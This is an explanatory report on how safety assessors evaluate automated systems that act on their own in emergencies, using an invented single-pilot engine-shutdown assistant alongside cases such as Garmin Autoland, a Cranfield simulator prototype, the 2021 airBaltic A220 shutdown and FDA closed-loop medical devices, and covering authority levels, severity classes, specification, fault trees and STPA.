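# Assessing AI systems that act on their own in emergencies and under high workload

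## What these systems do and how their failures are graded

An automated emergency system responds to a dangerous failure without waiting for instructions from a person. Such systems land aircraft, shut down engines, brake cars and restart computer services that have crashed. Many contain no machine learning and follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Newer designs may include parts trained on data.

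It is hard to judge whether these systems are safe enough to use, because emergencies are too rare to provide much experience and the person who might catch a mistake is often busy or absent. Civil aviation has a written method for making this judgment. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule, describes a system safety assessment as a structured process for finding the risks in the design of an aircraft's systems and showing that those systems meet safety requirements.

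In an invented example, an assistant on a twin-engined transport aeroplane with one pilot reads the temperatures of both engines. If one engine overheats and the pilot does not deal with it, the assistant cuts off that engine's fuel. (All figures given for this example are also invented.) An assessor must find out whether the assistant detects real overheating in time, how often a bad sensor could make it stop a healthy engine, what the pilot will be doing at that moment, and whether a lone pilot with a checklist would do just as well.

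An intervention is an action that the system takes on its own authority in response to an emergency or a degraded condition, and a demand is an occasion that calls for one. A missed intervention is a failure to meet a demand in time, as when the engine burns while the assistant does nothing or acts too late. An intervention is needless if there was no demand for it, as when the assistant stops an engine that was running well. The operator is the person who supervises the system or must take over from it, on the spot or remotely, and handback is the return of control to that person. The fallback is what the system does when it can no longer carry out its intervention. Degraded operation means carrying on with equipment, information or staff missing or impaired, as the aeroplane does once it is down to one engine.

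### Why the operator cannot simply do it

There are several reasons to let a machine act alone, and evidence that is sufficient for one may be useless for another. The operator may be absent, as when a web service fails while no engineer is on shift. Nobody is there to correct a failed intervention, so the fallback matters a great deal. The operator may also be incapacitated. Garmin built Autoland for this case, to land a light aircraft when its pilot cannot. Such a system must also determine whether the operator is incapacitated, and it can get that wrong.

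An overloaded operator is conscious and competent but has too much to do. The engine assistant is mainly for this case, which is probably the hardest to assess because the pilot is still flying, can still override the system, and has to deal with every alert it adds. Finally, an operator may be alert and unoccupied but still too slow. When a car must brake within a fraction of a second, the driver can't react in time to use a veto.

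One emergency can involve more than one of these cases. During an engine fire, a pilot may be unhurried at first, overloaded two minutes later, and then unconscious from smoke. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on how manufacturers can carry out the assessment, lists smoke and interrupted communication among the conditions that may make a crew less able to cope with a failure. It seems prudent to write down which cases the system is meant for and to claim nothing about the others without separate evidence.

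### How much authority the system has

A system can advise, act while a person retains a veto, or act with nobody supervising in real time. This report uses "intervention" only for actions a system takes on its own authority, although bad advice in an emergency can also kill people.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a more detailed scale. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels, from 0 to 3. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA splits each of Levels 1 to 3 in two. The two parts of Level 1 are helping a person with information and helping a person decide; the parts of Levels 2 and 3 differ in how much authority the end user keeps. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the invented engine assistant.

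| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person | The engine assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Logs temperatures for later study |
| 1A | Helps a person to take in and analyse information | Full | Shows that the left engine is heating up faster than the right |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Full | Recommends a shutdown, which the pilot carries out |
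| 2A | Acts automatically, while the person can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Runs through the shutdown steps on the pilot's order |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself, while the person can step in on every action | Partial | Begins the shutdown itself, and the pilot can stop it |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the person can override it where safety requires, after an alert | Limited | Shuts the engine down and alerts a supervisor, who can intervene |
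| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | Shuts the engine down with nobody able to intervene |

Systems that give advice are at Levels 0 and 1, and systems whose actions a person can veto are at Level 2. Level 3 systems act without continuous supervision, though at Level 3A a person can still override them late and in limited ways.

EASA gives each system a fixed level based on its highest capability, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. This matters in emergencies because the pilot's condition can affect which level seems right. Suppose the engine assistant announces a shutdown, waits ten seconds for a veto, and goes ahead if it hears nothing. With an attentive pilot, this looks like Level 2B. If the pilot is unconscious, nobody is supervising, and the assistant probably belongs at Level 3 if it is meant to work in that state. The case of an overloaded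 pilot is less clear, because the pilot can veto the shutdown but may be too busy to consider it. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

The scale has two limits for an assessor. First, it measures a system's authority, not the harm it could cause. A Level 3B system that dims the cabin lights is less worrying than a Level 1B system that recommends which engine to stop. Second, under the 2024 paper, EASA classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model, so an engine cut-out that follows fixed rules has no level, even if it behaves identically to one that uses machine learning. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It would extend the guidance to Level 3 and to symbolic AI, which works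 from explicit logic and knowledge. EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, from November 2025, are a separate document.

### Written rules and learned components

In a rule-based system, engineers write the conditions for acting. The engine assistant's rule might be to close the fuel valve if two independent sensors both read above the limit for five seconds and the other engine is delivering thrust. An assessor can read that rule, trace it to a requirement and test it just above and just below the limit.

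A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. In supervised learning, the most common case in EASA's guidance, developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, here perhaps recordings of engine temperature, vibration and fuel flow labelled "healthy" or "overheating". A learning algorithm compares the model's outputs with those labels and adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the error. No engineer writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work it out from the parameters. EASA therefore holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it, so an assessor has to assess the data set as well as the design.

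Rule-based systems, like learned ones, can be too complicated to test fully. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for highly integrated systems, and relies on development assurance, which means planned checks during development for errors in requirements, design and implementation. EASA extends the idea to "learning assurance", which must also provide confidence that the model performs well enough on new data and stays robust in all foreseeable conditions.

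Emergencies are rare, so developers have few examples for training and testing. Suppose an engine overheats badly enough to need shutting down once in 100,000 flight hours. A record of five million flight hours then contains about 50 such events, and the developers must hold some of them back for testing. A model that never called for a shutdown would be right in all but about 50 of those five million hours, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a model recognizes these emergencies.

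Emergencies also produce unusual inputs. An engine hot enough to need shutting down may have damaged its sensors and may be vibrating in ways that no recording captured. When readings fall far outside the training data, training has done little to constrain the system's output. A written rule can also be wrong in such a case, because whoever wrote it may not have foreseen the situation, but an assessor can work out what the rule will do. EASA therefore wants applicants to describe degraded modes as well as normal operation when they define how a system will be used, because that description determines which data the developers need to collect.

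Learned components can still be useful. A model may detect a pattern across several readings well before any one of them crosses a limit, and EASA notes that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Aviation assigns each component an assurance level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed. Under the 2024 paper, however, EASA will initially accept no supervised-learning components at the two strictest levels, which cover the most critical jobs. Many systems will combine learned and conventional components, and in those systems it matters which kind can take an action such as closing the fuel valve.

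Many emergency systems in service are rule-based, so most of the operating experience comes from them. An assessor can learn a good deal from that experience about alerts, handback and how people react to a machine that acts by itself, but very little about how a trained model behaves on readings that were not in its training data.

### Severity classes

In aviation, how rare a failure has to be depends on its severity class, which is based on the failure's worst credible effect. The FAA gives these classes and their probability limits for transport aeroplanes, in terms it has harmonised with EASA's.

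| Class | Effect on the aeroplane | Effect on the flight crew | Effect on other people | Highest allowed rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of function or safety margin | Slightly more work | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of function or safety margin | Significantly more work, or discomfort | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
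| Hazardous | Large loss of function or safety margin | Distress, or so much work that the crew may do tasks wrongly or leave them unfinished | Serious or fatal injury to a few | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacitation | Two or more deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit. The other limits are approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated rate up to twice the limit for a major failure and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. It does not require a calculation for minor failures. The definitions of major, hazardous and catastrophic are legally binding (*14 C.F.R. § 25.4*), but the numerical limits are guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another way of showing that its design complies.

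Workload is among the criteria for every failure class up to hazardous. An assistant that shuts down the correct engine but overwhelms the pilot with alerts has therefore failed in a way that can be graded, even if nothing else breaks.

The same malfunction can fall into different classes depending on the circumstances. A needless engine shutdown in cruise might be major, because the aeroplane flies on one engine and the pilot has significantly more to do. Just after take-off, with one pilot, it might be hazardous. If the other engine has already failed, it is catastrophic. The FAA requires assessors to take flight phase and bad weather into account where they make the effects worse, but to consider combinations of such factors only if they are likely to occur together. They often do occur together for an emergency system, since it acts when something else has already gone wrong.

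For failures in the catastrophic class, the FAA requires a low rate and also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe. It treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The rule therefore covers common causes, which are single events that defeat several protections at once. For example, if both engines' temperature readings pass through one computer, a fault in that computer could make the assistant shut down both engines. That design would not meet the requirement, however reliable the computer is estimated to be.

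### What one in a billion means

Suppose that 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years:

1,000 × 3,000 × 30 = 90 million flight hours, and 90 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.09 expected failures.

The whole fleet would have a chance of about 9% of ever meeting that particular failure.

The figure goes back to Concorde. As the FAA recounts, British regulators in the 1960s put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so for convenience they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. An aeroplane with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would reach three times the original allowance, and a new emergency system may well add to the count. The FAA responds that the numbers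 are not accident targets and that, together with fail-safe design, they have given acceptable results in service. That defence seems fair for conventional systems but is weaker for learned components, with which there is much less experience.

The limits are also set per flight hour, whereas the reliability of a system that acts only in emergencies is measured by its probability of failure on demand, the share of demands on which it fails. If the engine assistant faces a demand once in 100,000 flight hours and fails on one demand in 1,000, it misses an intervention once in 100 million flight hours. That rate is well within the limit if a missed intervention is graded hazardous, but ten times the limit if it is graded catastrophic. An error in the grading can therefore matter more than considerable work on reliability.

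### The order of the work

The FAA suggests first defining the system, its interfaces and its functions, then establishing whether it is complex or resembles something already in use. The assessor then finds and grades its failures before choosing how to show that it is safe enough. For a system that acts in emergencies, the assessor must next determine the operator credit, which is the reduction in risk claimed because the operator is expected to respond correctly. The assessor then tests the system in rare conditions and estimates its failure rate. The comparison with existing practice uses the risk ratio, which is the probability of the accident with the system divided by the probability without it. Some steps may need repeating. For example, if trials show that pilots have no time to use their veto, some failures will need a higher grade, and the assessor has to return to the grading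 step and work forward again.

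## Defining when the system may act and when it must hand back

An assessor cannot look for a system's failures until someone has written down what the system is supposed to do. For a system that acts in emergencies, the specification should define the trigger, the permitted actions, the time before acting, the operating conditions, the override, the handback and the fallback. The middle column below gives an invented first draft for the engine assistant. An assessor should return every line for revision, even though the draft sounds reasonable.

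| Item | First draft | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An engine overheats and the pilot does not deal with it | Has a pilot who decides to wait dealt with it? |
| Permitted actions | Secure the engine | Does that include cutting off its fuel? |
| Time before acting | Ten seconds' warning | Ten seconds from when, and is that enough? |
| Operating conditions | Normal flight | Does a steep climb count? |
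| Override | The pilot can intervene at any time | Does a veto stop one step or the whole system, and for how long? |
| Handback | The pilot takes over after the shutdown | How does the pilot learn which steps remain? |
| Fallback | The assistant switches itself off | What if it has already pulled back the throttle? |

### A prototype engine assistant

In *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) describe a real counterpart to the invented assistant, a prototype that works through the checklist for high engine oil temperature when one of an aeroplane's two pilots is incapacitated. They tested it at Cranfield University, in a flight simulator that the university developed with Rolls-Royce. They call the system "intelligent", but it ran a script that carried out each step when a timer expired, and they describe no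 learned component. The study is therefore evidence about pilots' reactions, not about trained models.

The researchers simulated an Airbus A330 in cruise near Heathrow and raised the oil temperature in its left engine. Before each step, the prototype waited five to ten seconds and showed a countdown so the pilot could check the step or stop it. Four professional pilots, averaging 5,475 flying hours, each flew alone. Two flew six scenarios and two flew eight. The scenarios differed in how the prototype communicated (coloured text, spoken narration, a throttle lever that moved by itself) and in whether the pilot was in the seat when the trouble began. The researchers then interviewed the pilots about what they had needed to know.

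A single pilot's confusion can expose a gap in a specification, so testing four pilots is useful, but four are far too few to show how often pilots would catch a wrong shutdown or what delay would be long enough. The researchers also briefed them for half an hour beforehand, so the study can't show how a surprised pilot would behave. The simulated aeroplane began too high to hold its altitude on one engine, so the pilots had to manage an urgent descent, which probably made the prototype's timing feel worse than it would have at a lower altitude.

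### Trigger

A trigger has to be something the system can measure, but often the condition that matters can't be measured directly. Garmin's Autoland, for example, can't directly measure whether the pilot is incapacitated. *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, lists what Autoland uses instead: loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight that the autopilot has to level out for some time, and a long period without pilot input. Anyone on board can also trigger it by pressing a button. The notice describes set conditions and programmed radio messages and mentions no machine learning, so Autoland's record also provides little evidence about learned components.

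When the cabin loses pressure, an emergency descent mode first takes the aircraft down, by default to 15,000 feet. If nobody has switched that mode off by then, Autoland activates. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that the system checks for a response from the pilot before activating. The reasoning is that a conscious pilot would have responded, so thin air may have made the pilot unconscious.

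On 20 December 2025, that reasoning led to the wrong conclusion. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes a flight from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, that lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The descent mode and Autoland engaged, and the aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation" as it flew itself to an airport near Denver, where it landed safely. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, neither pilot was incapacitated. They had chosen to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud and ice over mountains with an unexplained failure, and they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

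No independent account of that decision seems to exist. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes the FAA as saying that it was investigating and that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, was still deciding whether the event met its criteria. Neither agency appears to have published findings since. The operator has an interest in how its pilots' choice looks, but another pilot gave some support to part of its account. He told AIN that he heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency.

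If the operator is right, nothing malfunctioned. The trigger correctly detected low cabin pressure and no cancellation. But these were only a proxy for incapacitation, and the system could not distinguish pilots who were unable to cancel from pilots who chose not to. The false message did little harm this time, but a similar one could do more, because the CAA tells controllers and airports to assume a medical emergency on board whenever Autoland activates. A message such as "no response from pilot" would at least have avoided stating that the pilots were incapacitated.

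A vague trigger also makes the safety record hard to interpret. The Denver landing was a needless intervention if a demand for Autoland means an incapacitated crew, but a success if it means a crew that is safer with the machine flying. Unless the specification settles this in advance, the manufacturer can choose the more flattering answer afterwards. The choice matters a good deal because there are so few events to count. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system was installed on more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models, about 250 of them retrofits, six years after its first certification. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded real-world activation.

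Even that count depends on a definition. A 2026 paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems*, describes an earlier case near Austin, Texas, in September 2024, when an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet on approach. Preliminary data showed that the emergency landing system then activated twice, for ten seconds each time. The pilot landed the aircraft. A list of completed automatic landings would omit this case, although it looks like a needless activation, which an assessor would want to know about.

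The engine assistant has the same problem. In practice, "the pilot does not deal with it" might mean that nobody has moved the throttle or fuel switch. But one of the Cranfield pilots said he might use his authority as commander to keep the engine running, in which case he would have touched neither control. A better trigger would include a button the pilot can press to say "I have seen this and I am waiting". The specification would also need to name the sensors, the limit and how long the readings must stay above it. Choosing that limit is a separate problem, since it trades missed interventions against needless ones.

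### Permitted actions

"Secure the engine" could mean pulling back the throttle, which the pilot can undo in a second, or cutting off the fuel, which may be impossible to undo in time. A specification should list each action separately and identify which ones the system may take without confirmation. Otherwise, the assessor can't grade the worst effect of a needless intervention.

While advising on the design, the Cranfield pilots judged that turning off an engine's master switch was too significant to leave to the system alone. In a two-pilot crew, neither pilot moves such a switch until the other has confirmed it, partly to avoid stopping the wrong engine. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the system make one part of the movement and the pilot make the other.

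That would probably prevent some needless shutdowns, but a shutdown that requires the pilot to act offers no protection if the pilot has collapsed or is too busy to notice the request. The system may therefore need different permitted actions for an overloaded pilot and an incapacitated one. The trigger would then have to distinguish the two, which the Denver flight suggests is hard.

The specification should also set the order of actions. One pilot pointed out that the prototype had not set maximum continuous thrust on the good engine before shutting down the other, so the aircraft began to sink from its assigned altitude before anyone had arranged a descent with air traffic control. Every step the prototype took was on the checklist, but the omission still left the pilot with more to do.

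Speech should also count as an action, because it occupies a channel that the pilot needs. The Cranfield pilots objected to the system narrating each checklist item, mainly because it could drown out radio calls. They preferred chimes, with speech kept for important events. One rather liked the voice but wanted to be able to silence it. The researchers concluded from the interviews that narration had improved the pilots' awareness of what the system was doing, so the objections are more a reason to limit narration than to remove speech altogether.

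### Time before acting

The specification needs an earliest and a latest time for the action to take effect. The earliest time depends on how long the operator needs to object, and the latest depends on how fast the emergency develops. Without a latest time, assessors cannot tell which interventions came too late and so count as missed.

Suppose, in the invented example, that an overheating engine usually takes 120 seconds to go from its temperature limit to serious damage. The assistant needs 5 seconds to confirm the reading and 15 seconds to complete the shutdown:

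120 − 5 − 15 = 100 seconds available to the pilot.

The draft's ten-second warning would use only a tenth of that time. In a faster failure that allows 30 seconds, the same calculation leaves 10 seconds, just enough for the warning. A fixed delay short enough for the rare fast failure would therefore rush the pilot in the common, slower one. Varying the delay with how quickly the temperature is rising would be better, though it would give the assessor more to test.

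Measured response times are better evidence for a suitable delay than expert estimates, which are not enough on their own. At Cranfield, the pilots themselves supplied the timings for the checklist steps during the design work. When they flew the simulator, all four found the intervals too short to understand what the system was about to do and what the consequences would be.

Longer delays also have a drawback. One pilot observed that a countdown attracts attention, and that a pilot who watches it neglects almost everything else. Some pilots proposed a button instead, so that they could start the automatic steps when ready. A button suits a busy pilot who remembers to deal with the engine, but it doesn't help one who has forgotten.

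Systems in service wait very different lengths of time before acting. According to the CAA, Autoland allows up to 10 seconds for cancellation after someone presses the button and 2 minutes after an automatic trigger. The shorter delay makes sense because a button press is already some evidence that a person wants help. On the Airbus A350, IFATCA reports, an emergency descent begins if the crew has not reacted within 15 seconds of a depressurisation alert. Waiting is more dangerous in that case because the crew may be losing consciousness.

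### Operating conditions

The operating conditions are the circumstances in which the developer claims the system works. "Normal flight" is a poor description for an emergency system, which is needed when flight is no longer normal. The engine assistant's specification should at least define the flight phases, altitudes and sensor states it covers, and whether the assistant remains available in degraded operation. After one engine has stopped, for instance, the assistant should presumably lose its authority to stop the other.

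EASA's guidance asks for two descriptions when a system includes learned components. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint mostly about how to write these descriptions, explains that the operational domain covers the conditions for the whole system, while the operational design domain covers the learned component in finer detail, including the ranges and distributions of its inputs. Developers use the operational design domain to check whether their data are complete and representative, and to define what the component should do with inputs unlike its training data. Carmakers use the same term for the whole vehicle system, which causes confusion.

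The finer description matters for the engine assistant because a list of separate ranges can hide gaps. The training data might include high temperatures and strong vibration, but never both at once. A damaged engine could easily produce both, and a specification that gave only the two ranges would wrongly count that case as covered.

Rule-based systems need the same care. The CAA warns that Autoland does not account for other aircraft, will land even if the runway is blocked, and does not respond to instructions from the cockpit's collision-avoidance equipment. The FAA also states that this equipment is not linked to Autoland. IFATCA's paper claims that the aircraft can follow those instructions, but it cites a magazine article as its source, so the two regulators are probably right. If the controllers' own federation can be mistaken about this, a controller or nearby pilot could be too.

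The conditions can also change with a software update. According to the FAA's notice, which describes the first three aircraft types certified in 2020, Autoland does not check for notices of closed runways. By 2024, according to the CAA, recent versions could read digital notices and avoid airports that were clearly closed, but some aircraft still had older software. An assessment therefore has to name the software version it covers.

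### Override

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the autopilot's control panel. If someone cancels it by accident, the display shows passengers how to restart it, according to 50skyshades' *FAA certification for Garmin Autoland on general aviation aircraft achieved*.

An override that switches off the whole system discourages people from correcting small errors, even if it is easy to reach. One reason the operator gave for the Denver pilots' decision was that Garmin's emergency functions are "all-or-nothing". The pilots could communicate only within the system's limits, and to get full control of the radio they would have had to take back the flying as well. Similarly, any intervention by the pilot switched the Cranfield prototype off completely, so a pilot who wanted to postpone one step lost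 help with all the others when it was most useful.

A single switch still has the advantage that nobody has to wonder who is flying, whereas a system that gives up only some tasks can leave the pilot unsure which ones it has kept. A reasonable compromise for the engine assistant might be a "hold" button that pauses the sequence and a separate button that ends it.

The specification must also state how long a veto lasts. Suppose the pilot cancels the shutdown and the engine stays hot. If the assistant starts a new countdown straight away, the pilot has to keep cancelling while trying to fly. If a veto lasts for the rest of the flight, one hasty press removes the protection. The assistant could instead issue a new warning and restart the countdown only if the temperature rises by a further set amount.

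### Handback

Handback can happen because the system has finished, the operator has taken over, or the system has reached a step it is not allowed to perform. The third kind went badly at Cranfield, where the prototype completed part of the checklist and left critical items, including the fuel switch, to the pilot. One pilot complained of "picking up half a drill" without knowing when to step in. Another watched a countdown reach zero and saw nothing happen before he realised the step was his, so for a few seconds neither he nor the system was dealing with the engine.

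To prevent this, the specification should state what the display shows at handback (the steps done, the steps left and the reason for stopping), how the pilot accepts control, and what happens if the pilot doesn't accept. The prototype kept a timestamped record of each action, which a pilot returning to the cockpit could call up. One participant thought pilots would need training to look for automatic actions as soon as they came back.

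Medicine has a slower version of the problem. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers devices that measure something in a patient's body and adjust the treatment automatically, such as ventilators that respond to blood oxygen and pumps that respond to blood pressure. Many such devices act continuously, not only in emergencies, but a clinician may still have to take over suddenly. According to the FDA, one benefit of these devices is that they free caregivers from simple readjustments to attend to other care. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without checking it, and of designs whose workings are hard to see.

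Adjusting a drug every ten minutes keeps a nurse aware of how the patient is responding. When a pump takes over that task, the nurse has less work but may lose that awareness. If the alarm then reads only "automatic control off", the nurse may have to take over without knowing how the patient has been responding. The device should also show the recent trend, the current dose and how quickly someone needs to act.

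### Fallback

Switching off whenever something goes wrong is a simple fallback that suits some machines but is dangerous for many emergency systems. A patient on a ventilator may be unable to breathe without it. If a pump delivering a drug to support blood pressure stops, the pressure may collapse. The choice is less clear for an insulin pump. Stopping it may help if the patient's blood sugar is falling but does harm if the interruption lasts, while continuing at the last rate could cause a dangerous low. The right fallback depends on the patient's condition when the device fails, and the failed part may be the sensor that measures that condition.

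RegDesk, a company that follows medical-device regulation, reproduces the FDA's definition of a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Under this definition, an undetected fault triggers no fallback. If a sensor sticks at a plausible value, the device can keep treating the patient based on a reading that is no longer accurate, so the specification should list which faults the system can detect and how quickly. For control algorithms that use machine learning, the FDA gives no specific recommendations and advises manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan with the agency.

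An aircraft in flight cannot stop either. If Autoland loses its satellite navigation signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns, according to the FAA. This is safer than attempting a landing without knowing the aircraft's position, but the fuel will eventually run out, and there may be high ground ahead. An assessor should ask how long such a fallback remains safe and what happens after it.

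The engine assistant needs a fallback for each stage. If its computer fails before it has moved any controls, it can alert the pilot and leave the controls alone. If it fails after pulling back the throttle but before cutting the fuel, switching off would leave the aeroplane with little thrust from an engine that may still be overheating. A separate, simpler circuit might then finish the shutdown, or restore the throttle if the other engine is weak. Returning the job to the pilot is a fallback only if the pilot can do it, so the specification can't rely on it when the assistant acted because the pilot didn't respond.

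## Working out the worst case

Once the developers have specified what the engine assistant should do, the assessor can look for ways it could cause harm. A functional hazard assessment starts from the system's functions, a failure modes and effects analysis starts from its parts, and a fault tree starts from the accident. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the commands that the system and the people around it can give. The methods overlap a good deal, but an assessor who uses only one tends to miss problems that another would reveal.

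### Functions, parts and accidents

A functional hazard assessment can begin before anyone has designed the hardware. The assessor lists the assistant's functions, such as detecting overheating, warning the pilot and shutting down an engine. The assessor then asks what would happen if each function stopped, worked wrongly or operated when nobody needed it, and grades the effect in each phase of flight. Losing the warning function might be minor if the display shows the loss, because the pilot then knows to watch the temperatures. A silent loss is worse because the pilot may keep relying on the warning. The worst entry is probably a shutdown of the healthy engine just after take-off while the other engine overheats, which the assessor should grade catastrophic.

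A failure modes and effects analysis goes through the parts one at a time and traces each possible failure to its effect on the aeroplane. A temperature sensor could stick at a normal value and hide real overheating, or stick at a high value and contribute to a needless shutdown. The motor that closes the fuel valve could seize, and nobody would notice until an engine overheated. The method is good at finding hidden failures like that one but weaker on combinations of failures and on software, which doesn't wear out and can cause harm while running exactly as its programmers wrote it.

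A fault tree works backwards from one accident. The assessor joins the accident's causes with "and" where all of them must occur and with "or" where any one is enough. If the causes are independent and rare, their probabilities multiply at each "and" and roughly add at each "or".

Take the case where the assistant shuts down the healthy engine while the other overheats, again with invented figures. An engine overheats once in 100,000 flight hours. The assistant then stops the wrong engine if its command reaches the wrong valve, which has a chance of 1 in 100,000, or if a mechanic has swapped the two engines' sensor connections, which has happened on 1 aeroplane in 10,000:

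1/100,000 × (1/100,000 + 1/10,000) = 1.1 per billion flight hours.

That is slightly above the limit for a catastrophic failure. An assessor who forgot the swapped connections would get 0.1 per billion, which would appear to be ten times better than required, and the arithmetic would not reveal the omission. The assistant's rule that the other engine must be delivering thrust would not help, because an overheating engine can deliver thrust for some time. The tree does show that testing for swapped connections before each flight would remove most of the risk, while a better valve would hardly change it.

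### Unsafe commands when nothing has broken

STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. The analyst names the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Here the pilot can command the assistant, the assistant can command the fuel valve, and sensors and displays carry information back. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or cut it short. Finally, the analyst asks what information could have led the person or machine to act that way.

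The table applies these questions to the assistant's command to shut down an engine. It lists shutting down the wrong engine separately from other needless shutdowns because the consequences are much worse.

| Unsafe action | How it could happen with every part working | Worst credible effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | The pilot moves the throttle to begin a descent, and the assistant counts this as a response to the overheating | Engine fire |
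| Needless | A rapid change of power takes a healthy engine over the limit for a few seconds | Loss of half the thrust near the ground |
| Wrong target | The pilot has eased back the hot left engine and pushed up the right one, which now crosses the limit itself | Only the damaged engine is left |
| Too early | The assistant cuts the fuel before the other engine is giving enough thrust | The aeroplane sinks towards high ground or other traffic |
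| Too late | A fixed countdown keeps running while the engine fails quickly | Fire before the fuel stops |
| Stopped too soon | The pilot overrides one step, which switches off the whole assistant before it cuts the fuel | The pilot believes the engine is secure while fuel still flows to it |

Two of these rows, the shutdown before the other engine is ready and the override that switches everything off, come from the Cranfield prototype. Its pilots also worried that the system might shut down the wrong engine. Saunders and colleagues report that one pilot kept checking for this, with nobody else in the cockpit to confirm that the system had chosen the right one.

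A failure modes and effects analysis would probably miss the error in the wrong-target row, because no part has failed. The pilot's sensible action has changed what the readings mean. A possible remedy is to require the pilot's confirmation before the assistant stops an engine that began to overheat only after the pilot reduced thrust on the other.

The analyst should make a similar table for the pilot's commands and compare the two tables. If the pilot shuts down the right engine by mistake just as the assistant shuts down the left, the aircraft loses both engines, though either action alone would leave one running.

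A real airliner has lost both engines to an automatic shutdown, though neither engine had failed beforehand. On 11 July 2021, an airBaltic Airbus A220 was beginning its descent into Copenhagen when its autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, disengaged and a caution light showed that the right throttle had failed. According to FlightGlobal, the crew completed the checklist for that failure and continued the approach. When the main wheels touched the runway, both engines shut down without a command from the crew, but nobody was hurt. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's summary, *Air transportation safety investigation A21F0092* (2021), records that the aircraft left the runway safely, stopped on the taxiway and had to be towed to the gate.

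The engines had protective logic to detect high thrust that the pilot could not control. According to the FAA explanation quoted in Aviation Week's *FAA To Mandate Airbus A220 Engine Software Upgrade*, the autothrottle had commanded more thrust immediately before a pilot commanded idle, so the actual thrust briefly did not match the command. The logic treated this mismatch as a malfunction. The FAA's directive, quoted by AirInsight, adds that the software stored the fault, let the engines keep running in the air and shut them down on landing. Waiting until landing was safer than stopping both engines in flight, but the shutdown also cut hydraulic power and seriously weakened the brakes.

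These accounts describe a system with fixed trigger criteria and no learned component. They show that such a system can stop healthy engines after an ordinary sequence of commands, and that a second engine offers no protection when the same logic controls both. FlightGlobal's *A220 dual-engine shutdown probe cautions against ‘abrupt’ thrust-lever movement* reports that abrupt throttle movement could set off the false detection. The FAA required new crew procedures, and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, also revised the trigger criteria. A learned component might misread the same brief mismatch, and engineers would then have no single criterion to correct.

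### How good is STPA?

Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe how Rolls-Royce applied STPA to this kind of protection in 2014. The engine control system it analysed had already passed the standard reviews and flown for two years. The analysis found a catastrophic common-cause failure involving the engine, its controls, its sensors and the environment. It also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. The FAA approved systems with the same purpose on other aircraft without an STPA analysis, and two of those aircraft later had unexpected shutdowns of both engines. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, STPA had predicted the causes. Both events came before the one in Copenhagen.

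This is impressive, but Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the account relies partly on his conference presentation. With more than 30 causes on the list, some could also match a later accident by chance. To judge how well the method predicts, one would need to know how many of those causes turned out to matter.

Their report mainly described a trial by about 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard assessment. They then compared their results with problems that had appeared in service, which neither they nor the earlier teams had known about when they did their analyses. The participants had found real flaws that the earlier teams missed. All of them judged STPA better at identifying critical assumptions about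 people and automation, and most thought it would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice.

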